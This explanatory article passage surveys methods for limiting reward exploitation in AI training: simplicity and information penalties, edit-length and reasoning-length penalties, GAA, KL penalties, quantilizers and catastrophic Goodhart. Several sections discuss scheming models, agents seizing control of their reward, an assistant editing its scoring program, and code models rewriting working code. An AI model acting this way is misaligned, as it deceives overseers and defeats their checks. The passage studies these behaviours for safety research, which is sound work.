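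But the penalty corrects for the number of policies tested, not for their complexity. If the engineer had tested 1,000 simple policies and ten elaborate ones, the simple ones would have needed the deduction. Simplicity matters here only because there are fewer short descriptions than long ones.

The size of the correction also depends on how correlated the errors are. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both options always share the same error, this happens 50% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. For a thousand robot policies tested with one faulty sensor, the right correction might be closer to that for a few dozen policies with independent errors.

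Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment too. With three options truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate picks out the best one 73% of the time, with an average disappointment of 0.54. (The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to an error in their simulation.)

A large overestimate does not always mean that the engineer should choose from the smaller group. Suppose the true values of all 1,010 policies also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking elaborate policy then scores 4.58 and has a true value of 2.29, while the best-looking simple one scores 2.18 and has a true value of 1.09. The elaborate policy falls short of its score by more but is still the better choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior expectations about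 the options. Here that means halving every score, which leaves the order unchanged. Simple policies move up only if the engineer has reason to expect more of them or has measured them more accurately. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities.

*Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2016) develops a more formal version of the penalty. In it, a planner uses a sample of people to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a scholarship, and can choose among increasingly flexible classes of rules. The loss from using a class has two parts. Estimation error comes from picking the wrong rule within the class because the data are noisy. Approximation error is the gap between the best rule in the class and the best rule of all. As classes become more flexible, estimation error usually grows and approximation error usually shrinks.

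For a single class, the worst-case estimation error is at most proportional to √(V/n), where n is the number of people in the sample and V measures the flexibility of the class. V is the largest number of cases that the rules can divide up in every possible way. It is 2 for rules that set a cut-off on a student's average grade, so a class with a V of 8 needs four times as many people for the same guarantee. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's method picks the rule with the highest estimated benefit after subtracting a penalty for its class. They prove that it does nearly as well as if the planner had known which class to use. If the best rule is complicated and the sample is large, the method will choose a complicated rule.

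All of this corrects only errors in estimating the reward, not faults in the reward itself. Averaging over a million trials would cut the engineer's deduction from 1.70 to 0.0017, but the straight route would still outscore the detour. A designer could keep the penalty high to allow for faults in the reward, which might help if they affected policies independently, since the larger group would then contain more of the most overrated policies. But a reward that leaves out the vase overrates every route through the vase, including the simplest.

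### Randomness, prediction and rules that others can read

Common training methods offer only limited support for preferring simple policies. Three widely used algorithms, A3C, PPO and SAC, regularise the policy with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions rather than a simple rule for choosing them. The two aims conflict in some cases and agree in others. A policy that tosses a coin at every step has maximum entropy and a very short description, but a record of 100 of its choices takes 100 bits. Experiments that train agents to produce compressible behaviour penalise the length of such records, which differs from both the policy's entropy and the length of its description.

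The L2 penalty is common in networks that make predictions. Some versions of DQN, an algorithm that learned to play video games, use it on a network that predicts the reward that will follow each action. Versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero use it on networks that predict the results of a search. The ordinary argument for simple beliefs covers these cases, because the predictions can be right or wrong. But a simple rule for predicting reward can still lead to a complicated series of actions. Liu and colleagues' simulated bodies also did better with an L2 penalty, but the penalty keeps a network's weights small, which is not the same as giving it a short description.

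Simplicity is more clearly useful when other people are involved. People who share a room with the robot need to predict its movements, and a promise about its behaviour is useful only if they can tell when the robot has broken it. Complicated rules tend to have more borderline cases. Suppose the robot must stay out of a circle with a radius of 1 metre around the vase, and people can measure its position only to within 5 centimetres. They can't be sure whether the robot has broken the rule when it is in a strip 10 centimetres wide along the edge of the circle, which covers 0.63 square metres. If the boundary were jagged and three times as long, the strip would cover about three times as much floor, leaving more room for loopholes.

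This is a reason to prefer rules that people find simple. It gives little reason to prefer policies that are short only in a programming language, and it applies less to a robot that works alone.

### Four things called simple

Arguments about simplicity often move between objects that have quite different descriptions.

| Object | What has a short description | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
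| Hypothesis | How the world works | "The floor is level everywhere" |
| Algorithm in the network | The computation that produces the actions | "List the routes and take the shortest" |
| Policy | The action taken in each state | "Always step forward" |
| Utility function | What counts as a good result | "10 points for reaching the far side" |

An agent's weights, policy and goal can differ in complexity. A network may use millions of weights to carry out the simple policy "always step forward". The goal of winning at chess takes a few words to state, but the play that achieves it can be very hard to work out. A contract with 200 clauses may define a complicated goal for which the best policy is to do nothing.

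Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of how simple a network's algorithm is. One is the length of the program that would result from rewriting the algorithm in a language such as Python. This length depends partly on the language chosen. The other is the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. He finds the weight count more concrete, because a network has a limited number of weights, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other tasks that earn reward.

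Carlsmith uses these measures to examine an argument about scheming, where a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate a schemer, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with power. If training favours simple algorithms, it could produce a schemer with the simplest of these goals, whereas far fewer goals fit a model that really wants what its designers specified. On this argument, a preference for simplicity makes training more likely to produce a schemer.

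He then estimates how much simplicity the schemer gains. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so a schemer that left honesty out of its goal would save about a millionth of the network. But a capable model needs the concept anyway to understand the world, so its goal only has to refer to the existing concept. Picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion.

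However, a schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to stop, and this reasoning may take up weights too. If selection for simplicity were very strong, and maximising hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small. His figures are rough guesses, and they don't support the hope that simpler algorithms have better goals.

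### A simple goal that fits the behaviour

Carlsmith also points out that a preference for simple beliefs can succeed because there are facts for the beliefs to match. Unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no "true goal" that a simple goal is more likely to match. An owner's wishes might seem to be an exception, since they are facts about the owner that a robot could try to infer from the owner's behaviour.

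Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity doesn't settle this case either. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows π perfectly, including every mistake the person makes, and has to recover p and R from it.

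Suppose the owner carries boxes carefully but sometimes breaks a vase. Each row of the table fits the owner's behaviour exactly.

| Interpretation | What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Delivered boxes and unbroken vases | Fairly well, with lapses |
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Follows π whatever the reward |
| Greedy | 1 point for each action that π prescribes | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
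| Anti-greedy | −1 point for each action that π prescribes | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Reversed | The exact opposite of the sensible goal | Turns the reward upside down, then plans like the sensible owner |

The proof compares description lengths. Applying a planner to a reward function is a short operation, so the policy π can't be much more complex than any planner-reward pair that produces it. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs each consist of π and a few extra instructions, so they can't be much more complex than π and are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so its length is about the same, even though it implies that the owner wants the opposite.

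The result requires a reasonable programming language, in which those few extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the code "00" and every other pair a very long code, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the simplest ones. Their main evidence is that a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time.

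A preference for simplicity could not reliably tell the sensible pair from the indifferent and reversed pairs, even if the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to state what they want and how they plan, as a critic could argue. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other, but the indifferent and reversed pairs would be only slightly longer.

Further observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows everything the owner would do. A robot that relied on simplicity alone could conclude that its owner wants nothing, or wants the vases broken. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people understand each other because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption might be that an owner who drops a vase and then curses did not want to drop it.

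## Training agents to act in simple ways

Although the general argument for simple policies is weak, several groups have trained agents to behave simply. Most wanted faster learning or more reliable machines. Some groups penalise actions that follow no pattern, and others penalise an agent for needing too much information about its surroundings. With language models, they usually penalise the amount of text the model writes or changes.

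### The code length of a path

Suppose the robot has to reach a point six squares up and six squares to the right. One path, URURURURURUR, repeats "up, right" six times. Another, URRUUURURRRU, reaches the same point in the same number of moves but follows no pattern.

A simple compression program can write either path as a list of instructions, each saying "go back some moves, copy some moves from there, then add one new move". The regular path takes three instructions: add U, add R, then go back 2, copy 9 and add R. (A copy can include moves it has just written.) The irregular path takes six, because none of its copies is longer than three moves. Each instruction takes nine bits, four for each of the two numbers and one for the new move, so the codes are 27 and 54 bits long. Listing the moves one by one would take only 12 bits, so this kind of code saves space only on longer paths. A regular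 path of 120 moves still takes three instructions, or 45 bits with seven bits for each number to allow for longer copies.

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, turned code length into an action penalty. Their agents maximise the discounted total of

reward − α × complexity,

where α is the penalty weight. They compared four agents that differ in the complexity term. In the table, π is the probability that the policy gives to the action it takes, and each figure is the total for the whole path.

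| Agent | Complexity of one action | Regular path | Irregular path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | ln π | 0 | 0 |
| MIRACLE | ln π − ln(how often the agent takes this action overall) | 8.32 nats | 8.32 nats |
| SPAC | ln π − ln(probability of this action, predicted from the previous ones) | 1.26 nats | 8.32 nats |
| LZ-SAC | ln π + increase in code length | 27 bits | 54 bits |

These figures are for a robot that is certain to follow its path, so ln π is zero. The figures for SPAC also use assumed probabilities for its predictor: 0.5 for the first move, then 0.95 for each later move on the regular path and 0.5 for each later move on the irregular one. With α = 0.1, the value that Saanum and colleagues used in almost every task, LZ-SAC would subtract 2.7 points for the regular path and 5.4 for the irregular one, before discounting. SAC and MIRACLE treat the paths the same, because they score each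 action separately and both paths contain six moves of each kind.

SPAC's predictor learns from the agent's behaviour. If the robot took the same irregular path every day, a good enough predictor would memorise it, and the penalty would fall towards that of the regular path. The penalty would then reflect how habitual the path is more than how simple it is. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated predictor could learn complex sequences, and suggest penalising the predictor's description length as well. LZ-SAC avoids this problem because its compression program, LZ4, has fixed rules.

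### Training on compressible actions

LZ-SAC learns in a repeating loop:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each state, action and reward.
2. The program draws 128 stored moments at random, along with the actions that led up to each.
3. It rounds the actions to hundredths and compresses the sequence with and without the policy's next action. The difference in length is the increase in code length.
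4. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the future reward minus the penalties.
5. At every second step, training adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly and that add little to the code.

SPAC works the same way, except that it replaces LZ4 with a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained alongside the policy.

Saanum and colleagues tested the agents on eight tasks with simulated bodies, such as walking and swimming, with five runs of a million steps for each. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE in most tasks, often finished with a higher return, and never did worse than SAC. Making SAC less random didn't raise its performance to LZ-SAC's level, so LZ-SAC's advantage didn't come only from making single actions more predictable. SPAC did best in two tasks but earned only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return in the hopping,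 running and walking tasks. SPAC simplified its movements more drastically, holding some joints still and switching others between two extremes, and one of its walkers pushed itself along mostly with its left leg.

The evidence on robustness is mixed. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, LZ-SAC kept the highest average return at every noise level. But its return fell to 28% of its noise-free level, a slightly larger proportional loss than that of SAC, which fell to 30%. SPAC and MIRACLE had lower returns without noise but lost a smaller proportion of them.

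Another test gave clearer support to the idea that good movement is often repetitive. The researchers let each agent choose its first 15 actions normally, then generated the rest from the penalty's predictions, without further observations of the body. Even LZ4, a general-purpose compression algorithm, produced better running and walking than the predictions from SAC's and MIRACLE's penalties.

### Paying for observations

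*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalises the information that a policy takes from its observations. Its method, RPC, maximises return while capping this information at a fixed number of bits. A robot that repeats "up, right" needs to observe very little, because it can work out its next move from its last one.

RPC trains three networks together. An encoder turns each observation into a short summary, with some randomness. A model predicts the next summary from the current summary and action, and a policy chooses actions from the summaries alone. At each step the agent earns

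reward − λ × [log(probability of the summary under the encoder) − log(probability that the model predicted)].

The bracket measures how much information the observation added to the model's prediction. Suppose the robot looks at the floor and the encoder gives the summary "clear" a probability of 0.98. If the model also gave "clear" a probability of 0.98, the bracket is zero. If the model gave it 0.5, the bracket is log₂(0.98/0.5), or 0.97 bits. The bracket's average over the possible summaries is the KL divergence of the encoder's probabilities from the model's.

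During training, a critic learns to predict the reward after this deduction. The program then adjusts all three networks to increase the critic's estimate and reduce the deduction, so the agent learns to predict better and to stay in situations that are easy to predict. The program also raises λ, the deduction per bit, when the policy uses more bits than its limit and lowers it when the policy uses fewer.

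On a simulated walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation, RPC earned a return of 3,562. The best alternative, which used a network with memory, earned 1,978, and methods that compress each observation separately earned about 530. RPC also earned more than the alternatives when many observations were missing, and its compressed policies performed better with heavier bodies and on slippery ground. When an adversary interfered with a four-legged robot, policies using 3 bits or more fell onto their backs, while those using fewer bits stayed upright.

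There is also some evidence of generalisation. After learning to push an object to different places, RPC could reuse its summaries as ready-made movements, which made learning three new tasks much faster. On the hardest task, pushing an object around a wall, ordinary reinforcement learning trained from scratch eventually did better.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that a policy acting on the model's predictions alone loses at most R√(C/2) in return, where R is the highest possible return and C is the information used per episode. If C is 0.02 nats, the loss is at most 10% of R, but if C is 2 nats, the bound is R and guarantees nothing. A policy that uses 0.3 bits (about 0.2 nats) per observation passes 2 nats after about ten observations, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

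The result most relevant to safety comes from two simulated driving tasks. Compressed policies overtook fewer cars and kept a larger distance from the car in front. Driving within 15 metres of another car took more bits, and a policy could avoid using these extra bits by staying more than 30 metres behind. The reward did not specify a following distance, though it did require the car to avoid collisions.

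A penalty on information can make an agent more careful about harms that the reward already includes, but it gives the agent no reason to look for other harms. Suppose the vase is in the robot's way on half of the crossings, and the robot must spend one bit to find out. If the reward includes the 5-point loss for breakage, checking first and going round only when necessary returns 5.94 on average, minus the penalty λ for that bit. Always going round returns 5.31. If λ is above about 0.62 points, the robot goes round every time, which is the more cautious habit. But if the reward leaves out the vase, the robot never checks and drives straight through.

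### Smaller edits and shorter reasoning

Language models often do more than their users ask. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, study "over-editing", where a model fixes a bug but also rewrites code that already worked. In one example, changing one line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The researchers inserted small faults into 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each.

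Their measure counts how many tokens, such as names and symbols, a program would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the faulty code into the repaired code. It then divides this by the length of the longer version. Subtracting the same figure for the smallest repair gives the excess edit. In training, a repair that passes the tests earns

0.1 − excess edit,

and a repair that fails earns −0.2. A working repair with an excess of 0.05 therefore earns 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.25 earns −0.15. Above 0.3, a working repair scores worse than a broken one.

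For each faulty program, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model wrote 16 repairs, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring ones more likely. On kinds of fault absent from training, the model rewarded only for correctness produced working repairs 73.5% of the time, with an average excess of 0.189. Adding the edit penalty raised the success rate to 78.2% and reduced the average excess to 0.050. The model's score on a general programming test hardly changed, going from 32.6% to 33.2%. On real bugs in Java, a language not covered in training, the penalty reduced the average edit from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the success rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%.

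Over-editing can change how code behaves. In a sample of 530 working but heavily rewritten repairs by leading models, 34.7% changed what the function returned, its side effects or the data it modified. But the training results are measured in edited tokens, which are a poor guide to harm because changing one word can switch off a security check. Prompting can also reduce over-editing. Asking leading models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess from 0.195 to 0.131.

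Other developers shorten a model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, to save computing time. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects safety. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The HarmBench figure is the share of its 400 harmful requests that received a safe response. The AgentHarm figure is the share of its 176 harmful tasks, which involve using tools, that the model completed.

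| Method of shortening | HarmBench, safe responses | AgentHarm, completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1-Exact (reinforcement learning) | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| L1-Max (reinforcement learning) | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Instruction to "be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip (removing words from the reasoning) | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Preference training that takes safety into account | 65.0% | 55.4% |

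The share of safe responses was about 10 points lower for both L1 models, even though they improved on a multilingual knowledge test. The increase of about 6 points on AgentHarm is weaker evidence, because its 176 tasks are variations on only 44. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the L1 models had extra training that the original model didn't have.

Results differed on other models. L1 made little difference to the safety of a 1.5-billion-weight model, but on questions that the supplied text couldn't answer, the share of replies that said so fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. On a version of DeepSeek-R1, the safety-aware method raised the share of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%, so shortening the reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe.

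The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds no agreement on how the length of reasoning affects safety. Some of the studies it covers suggest that longer reasoning helps a model notice and correct an unsafe answer. Others find more unsafe material in long reasoning than in the answers, or find that short, fixed forms of reasoning are about as safe.

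### Success that depends on one word

Of these experiments, only the tests on harmful requests measure safety directly. The experiments with simulated bodies, cars and code repairs provide evidence about performance and robustness, because none of them used a reward with a known flaw. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* (2024) presents GAA, a method that targets faulty rewards in language models.

GAA is based on the idea that a model is probably exploiting a fault if a tiny change in its behaviour brings a huge gain. Good writing depends on many words working together, so changing one word should seldom transform the score. A commenter compares this to an exam, where cheating is a "sharp" plan because small errors ruin it. A tired student who does the maths honestly might score 60% instead of 80%, while one who cheats might get caught and score zero instead of 100%.

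At each position in a text, ordinary training picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. GAA also identifies the most probable token, without adding it to the text, and estimates how much more reward it would bring than a typical choice. If this gain is unusually large, training makes that token less likely, with a penalty that grows with both the gain and the token's probability. The ordinary update also varies in size, from double its usual strength when the top token is improbable to zero when that token is certain.

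The experiment used GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward was a score for positive sentiment, usually between −0.5 and 0.5, but any text containing "Nietzsche" scored 1.0. After training, the word appeared in 85% of the texts from 50 ordinary models and in 26% of those from 50 GAA models. The two groups' sentiment scores without the bonus differed by about 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

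This is direct evidence that GAA reduces reward hacking, but the conditions were favourable. The reward's fault was a bonus for a single word, and GAA penalises single tokens, so one commenter asked whether it would still work if two words earned the bonus. The GAA models also stayed much closer to the original model than the ordinarily trained ones did, so part of the effect may come from the models changing less. Near the end of training, the GAA models' average reward began to rise above 0.5, which suggests exploitation, so GAA may only have delayed the problem. Training with GAA took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long, depending on batch size and text length.

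A second experiment tested whether hacking models also sit on sharp peaks in the space of weights. GAA's developer trained ten ordinary models with a faulty reward and with a sound one, then moved their weights in the direction where the reward curved most steeply. The hacking models were on much taller peaks. When only the last layer of weights moved, the hacking models' reward fell sharply on one side, while the other models' reward hardly changed. Ackermann and colleagues, who penalise steep slopes in the space of weights, later reported a similar link. In one run, the slopes grew steeper as the true reward collapsed.

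### Dangerous plans can be simple

A critic commenting on GAA argued that a plan's simplicity and tolerance for errors don't show whether it is good, because some worthwhile problems have no simple, reliable solution and some harmful plans are both simple and reliable. These include plans to seize control of whatever issues the reward. On this view, designers can't avoid judging plans by what they do.

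A defender of GAA replied that simple, reliable plans are more likely to be desirable, but called this "a heuristic, not a proof". The defender agreed that real problems sometimes require complicated, unreliable plans, but said that a person who finds only such a plan typically looks for another plan or another problem. The defender also worried about "the other side of the heuristic failure", which presumably means harmful plans that are simple and reliable.

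GAA's developer added that a plan can be simple to describe and still be sharp, meaning that a small mistake can ruin it. If taking control of the reward requires five exact actions, an agent that gets only four right may gain almost nothing, so GAA might penalise the plan despite its short description. The critic expected such a penalty to produce either a robust but unintelligent policy or a self-correcting plan to seize the reward.

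Arithmetic supports the critic's second possibility. If each of the five actions fails 5% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 77% of the time. If the agent can notice a failure and retry each action once, this rises to 99%. Another commenter gave a similar example, in which a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier scores 100 points for a safe landing, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for ejecting over the sea. Attempting the landing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 91% of the time. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react should eject, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct mistakes and land. A penalty on sharp plans may therefore offer less protection as agents become more capable, because a skilled agent can carry out the same harmful plan with room for error.

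A more basic problem with penalising complicated behaviour is that the harmful behaviour may be the simplest available, as the robot's straight route is. In one version of the GAA experiment, the reward rose with every appearance of "Nietzsche", and the ordinary models learned to write the word incessantly. LZ4 would compress that text to almost nothing, so a penalty on code length would have encouraged the exploit.

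## Penalising departures from a trusted policy's actions

Penalties on complicated or fragile behaviour depend on a guess about what bad behaviour looks like. A developer who already has a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a language model trained to imitate people, can penalise departures from that policy instead. An exploit that this reference policy would almost never choose then becomes expensive, however simple it is. Training with the usual version of the penalty maximises

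expected proxy reward − β × KL(policy‖reference policy).

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug. The assistant can write an ordinary fix, write an excellent one, or edit the scoring program to report a very high score.

| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent repair | 0.0999 | 2 | 2 |
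| Exploit | 0.0001 | 10 | −100 |

Let π₀ stand for the reference policy and r(a) for the proxy reward of action a. The policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all the actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula as r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z and substitute it for the reward in the objective. For any policy π, the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

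β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Every β points of extra reward multiply an action's odds relative to another action by e, or about 2.72. The exploit scores 9 points more than the ordinary repair, so its odds relative to that repair rise by a factor of 8,103 at β = 1 and 90 at β = 2.

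| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploit | Divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.06% | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.84% | 0.043 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% | 3.13 | −40.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 9.21 | −99.97 |

With these rewards, no value of β does better than the reference policy. A penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also holds back the excellent repair. If the exploit's true reward were −20 instead of −100, β = 5 would beat the reference, but only by 1.107 to 1.098.

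The right β also depends on the size of the scoring error. If the exploit scored 20 instead of 10, its probability at β = 2 would be 56%. A developer can get a guarantee only by limiting the range of the rewards. If all proxy rewards lie within a range of R points, no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(R/β). With the original score of 10, R is 9, so no action's probability can rise more than 90-fold at β = 2, and the exploit's rises 84-fold.

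### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer limits this factor directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the design at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy.

At q = 0.1, the exploit and the excellent repair together make up exactly the top tenth of the assistant's reference policy. Dividing their probabilities by 0.1 gives 0.1% for the exploit and 99.9% for the excellent repair. The average true reward is then 1.90, compared with 1.09 for the reference policy.

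The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most π₀(a)/q for every action, so

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × Σ π₀(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The exploit's hidden cost is 110 points, the difference between 10 and −100. The expected cost is 0.011 points under the reference policy and 0.11 under the quantilizer, exactly ten times as much.

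A program can get the same guarantee by drawing ten actions from the reference policy and taking the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular action is among the ten is at most ten times its original probability. The assistant would then choose the exploit 0.1% of the time and the excellent repair 65% of the time.

A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare actions, because it limits the average logarithm of the change in probability. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference policy. The best policy under a KL penalty with β at about 1.05 has the same divergence, but it chooses the exploit 31% of the time.

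The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains why Taylor's bound is the best possible if designers know only the reference policy's average hidden cost. In the worst case, all of that cost comes from the action whose probability has risen most, so a policy that makes some action 50 times as likely could have 50 times the reference policy's average hidden cost. Among policies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward, because it makes the best-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and never takes the rest.

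The post also warns about a rule that resembles the KL penalty. Under this rule, an agent scores each action by its reward minus λ × ln(1/π₀(a)), a penalty for being unlikely under the reference policy, and takes the highest-scoring action. At λ = 1 the assistant would always choose the ordinary repair, which scores 0.89 against 0.79 for the exploit, but at λ = 0.98 it would always choose the exploit. The KL penalty avoids this sudden switch because it also penalises putting all the probability on one action.

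### What the quantilizer's bound needs

The bound is useful only if the reference policy's expected harm is small. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one once in a thousand decisions. The assistant's average true reward would be 1.18 at q = 0.5, 1.90 at q = 0.1 and 0.98 at q = 0.01, and at q = 0.0001 it would always choose the exploit. To choose q well, the developer needs some idea of how common exploits are.

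There must also be no hidden benefits. Suppose the reference policy has a 5% chance of taking an action with a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and a 5% chance of taking one with a hidden loss of 1,000 points. These effects cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.05 might select only the harmful action. According to *When to use quantilization*, if hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, choosing the highest-scoring action can be reasonable.

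Even with costs only, imitation is best for many reward functions. Quantilizing helps when some fairly common actions, such as the excellent repair, are much better than average. The post concludes that experiments have not yet shown whether important real tasks have such actions.

One of its readers applies the idea to hiring teachers by their pupils' test scores. A school could choose at random among the candidates above a threshold score, which works if the pool contains only a limited amount of faked performance. But teachers who know about the threshold may teach to the test, so the pool could get worse.

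Quantilizers have more difficulty with long jobs. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three particular commands in a row, and the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1. Each command can become ten times as likely, so the disaster can become 1,000 times as likely. If the agent ranked complete plans instead, the disaster could become at most ten times as likely. But the best tenth of people's plans for a long job may be only slightly better than their average plan.

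MIRI also discusses the objection that an agent looking for a merely good plan might build another agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer would rarely do this if its reference policy rarely did. All of these protections depend on which actions are rare under the reference policy.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines KL penalties when errors in the reward can be arbitrarily large. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, eᵗˣ × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t.

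Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x² for any x above 1, which is a heavy tail. The chance of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a million. A policy that raises this chance to 1% and otherwise behaves like the reference gains about 20 points on average, at a divergence of 0.082 nats. The same gain requires even less divergence when the rewards are rarer and larger. A policy that gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 attempts also gains about 20 points, but its divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

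If the chance of a reward above x under the reference policy were e⁻ˣ, which is a light tail, gaining 20 points of average reward from rewards above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 20 nats. Such rewards would be too rare under the reference policy for an agent to exploit them while staying close to it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. The proof extends to language models because each new token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher average true reward than the reference does, so nearly all the apparent gain is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure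 stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero raises the average true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues find the same split for an agent that chooses at random among actions scoring above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. When the score is the sum of a heavy-tailed error and a true reward with a much lighter tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. As the threshold rises, the average true reward therefore falls back to what it would be without selection. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, the average true reward keeps rising.

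To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models, networks trained to predict people's preferences. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, but its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for unusually high-scoring text found little to exploit. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the original model and gain less than 0.03 points.

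These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues also think errors in practice are probably not independent of the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked so far.

The harmful policies in their proof are only some of those that score well, and training with a fixed β might not find them. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about the common practice of adjusting β to keep the divergence near a target. Once the divergence reaches the target, the policy can still raise the proxy reward by making its occasional exploits more extreme. Training may then reduce the quality of its ordinary replies to leave more of the divergence for these exploits.

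Capping each reward at a fixed upper limit prevents the catastrophic case. Capping only the average would allow rare, enormous errors. A capped reward can still be wrong, as the assistant's exploit shows.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

A language model's reference policy is usually a network that predicts what people would write, which is not the same as a group of trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this difference becomes dangerous as agents become more capable.

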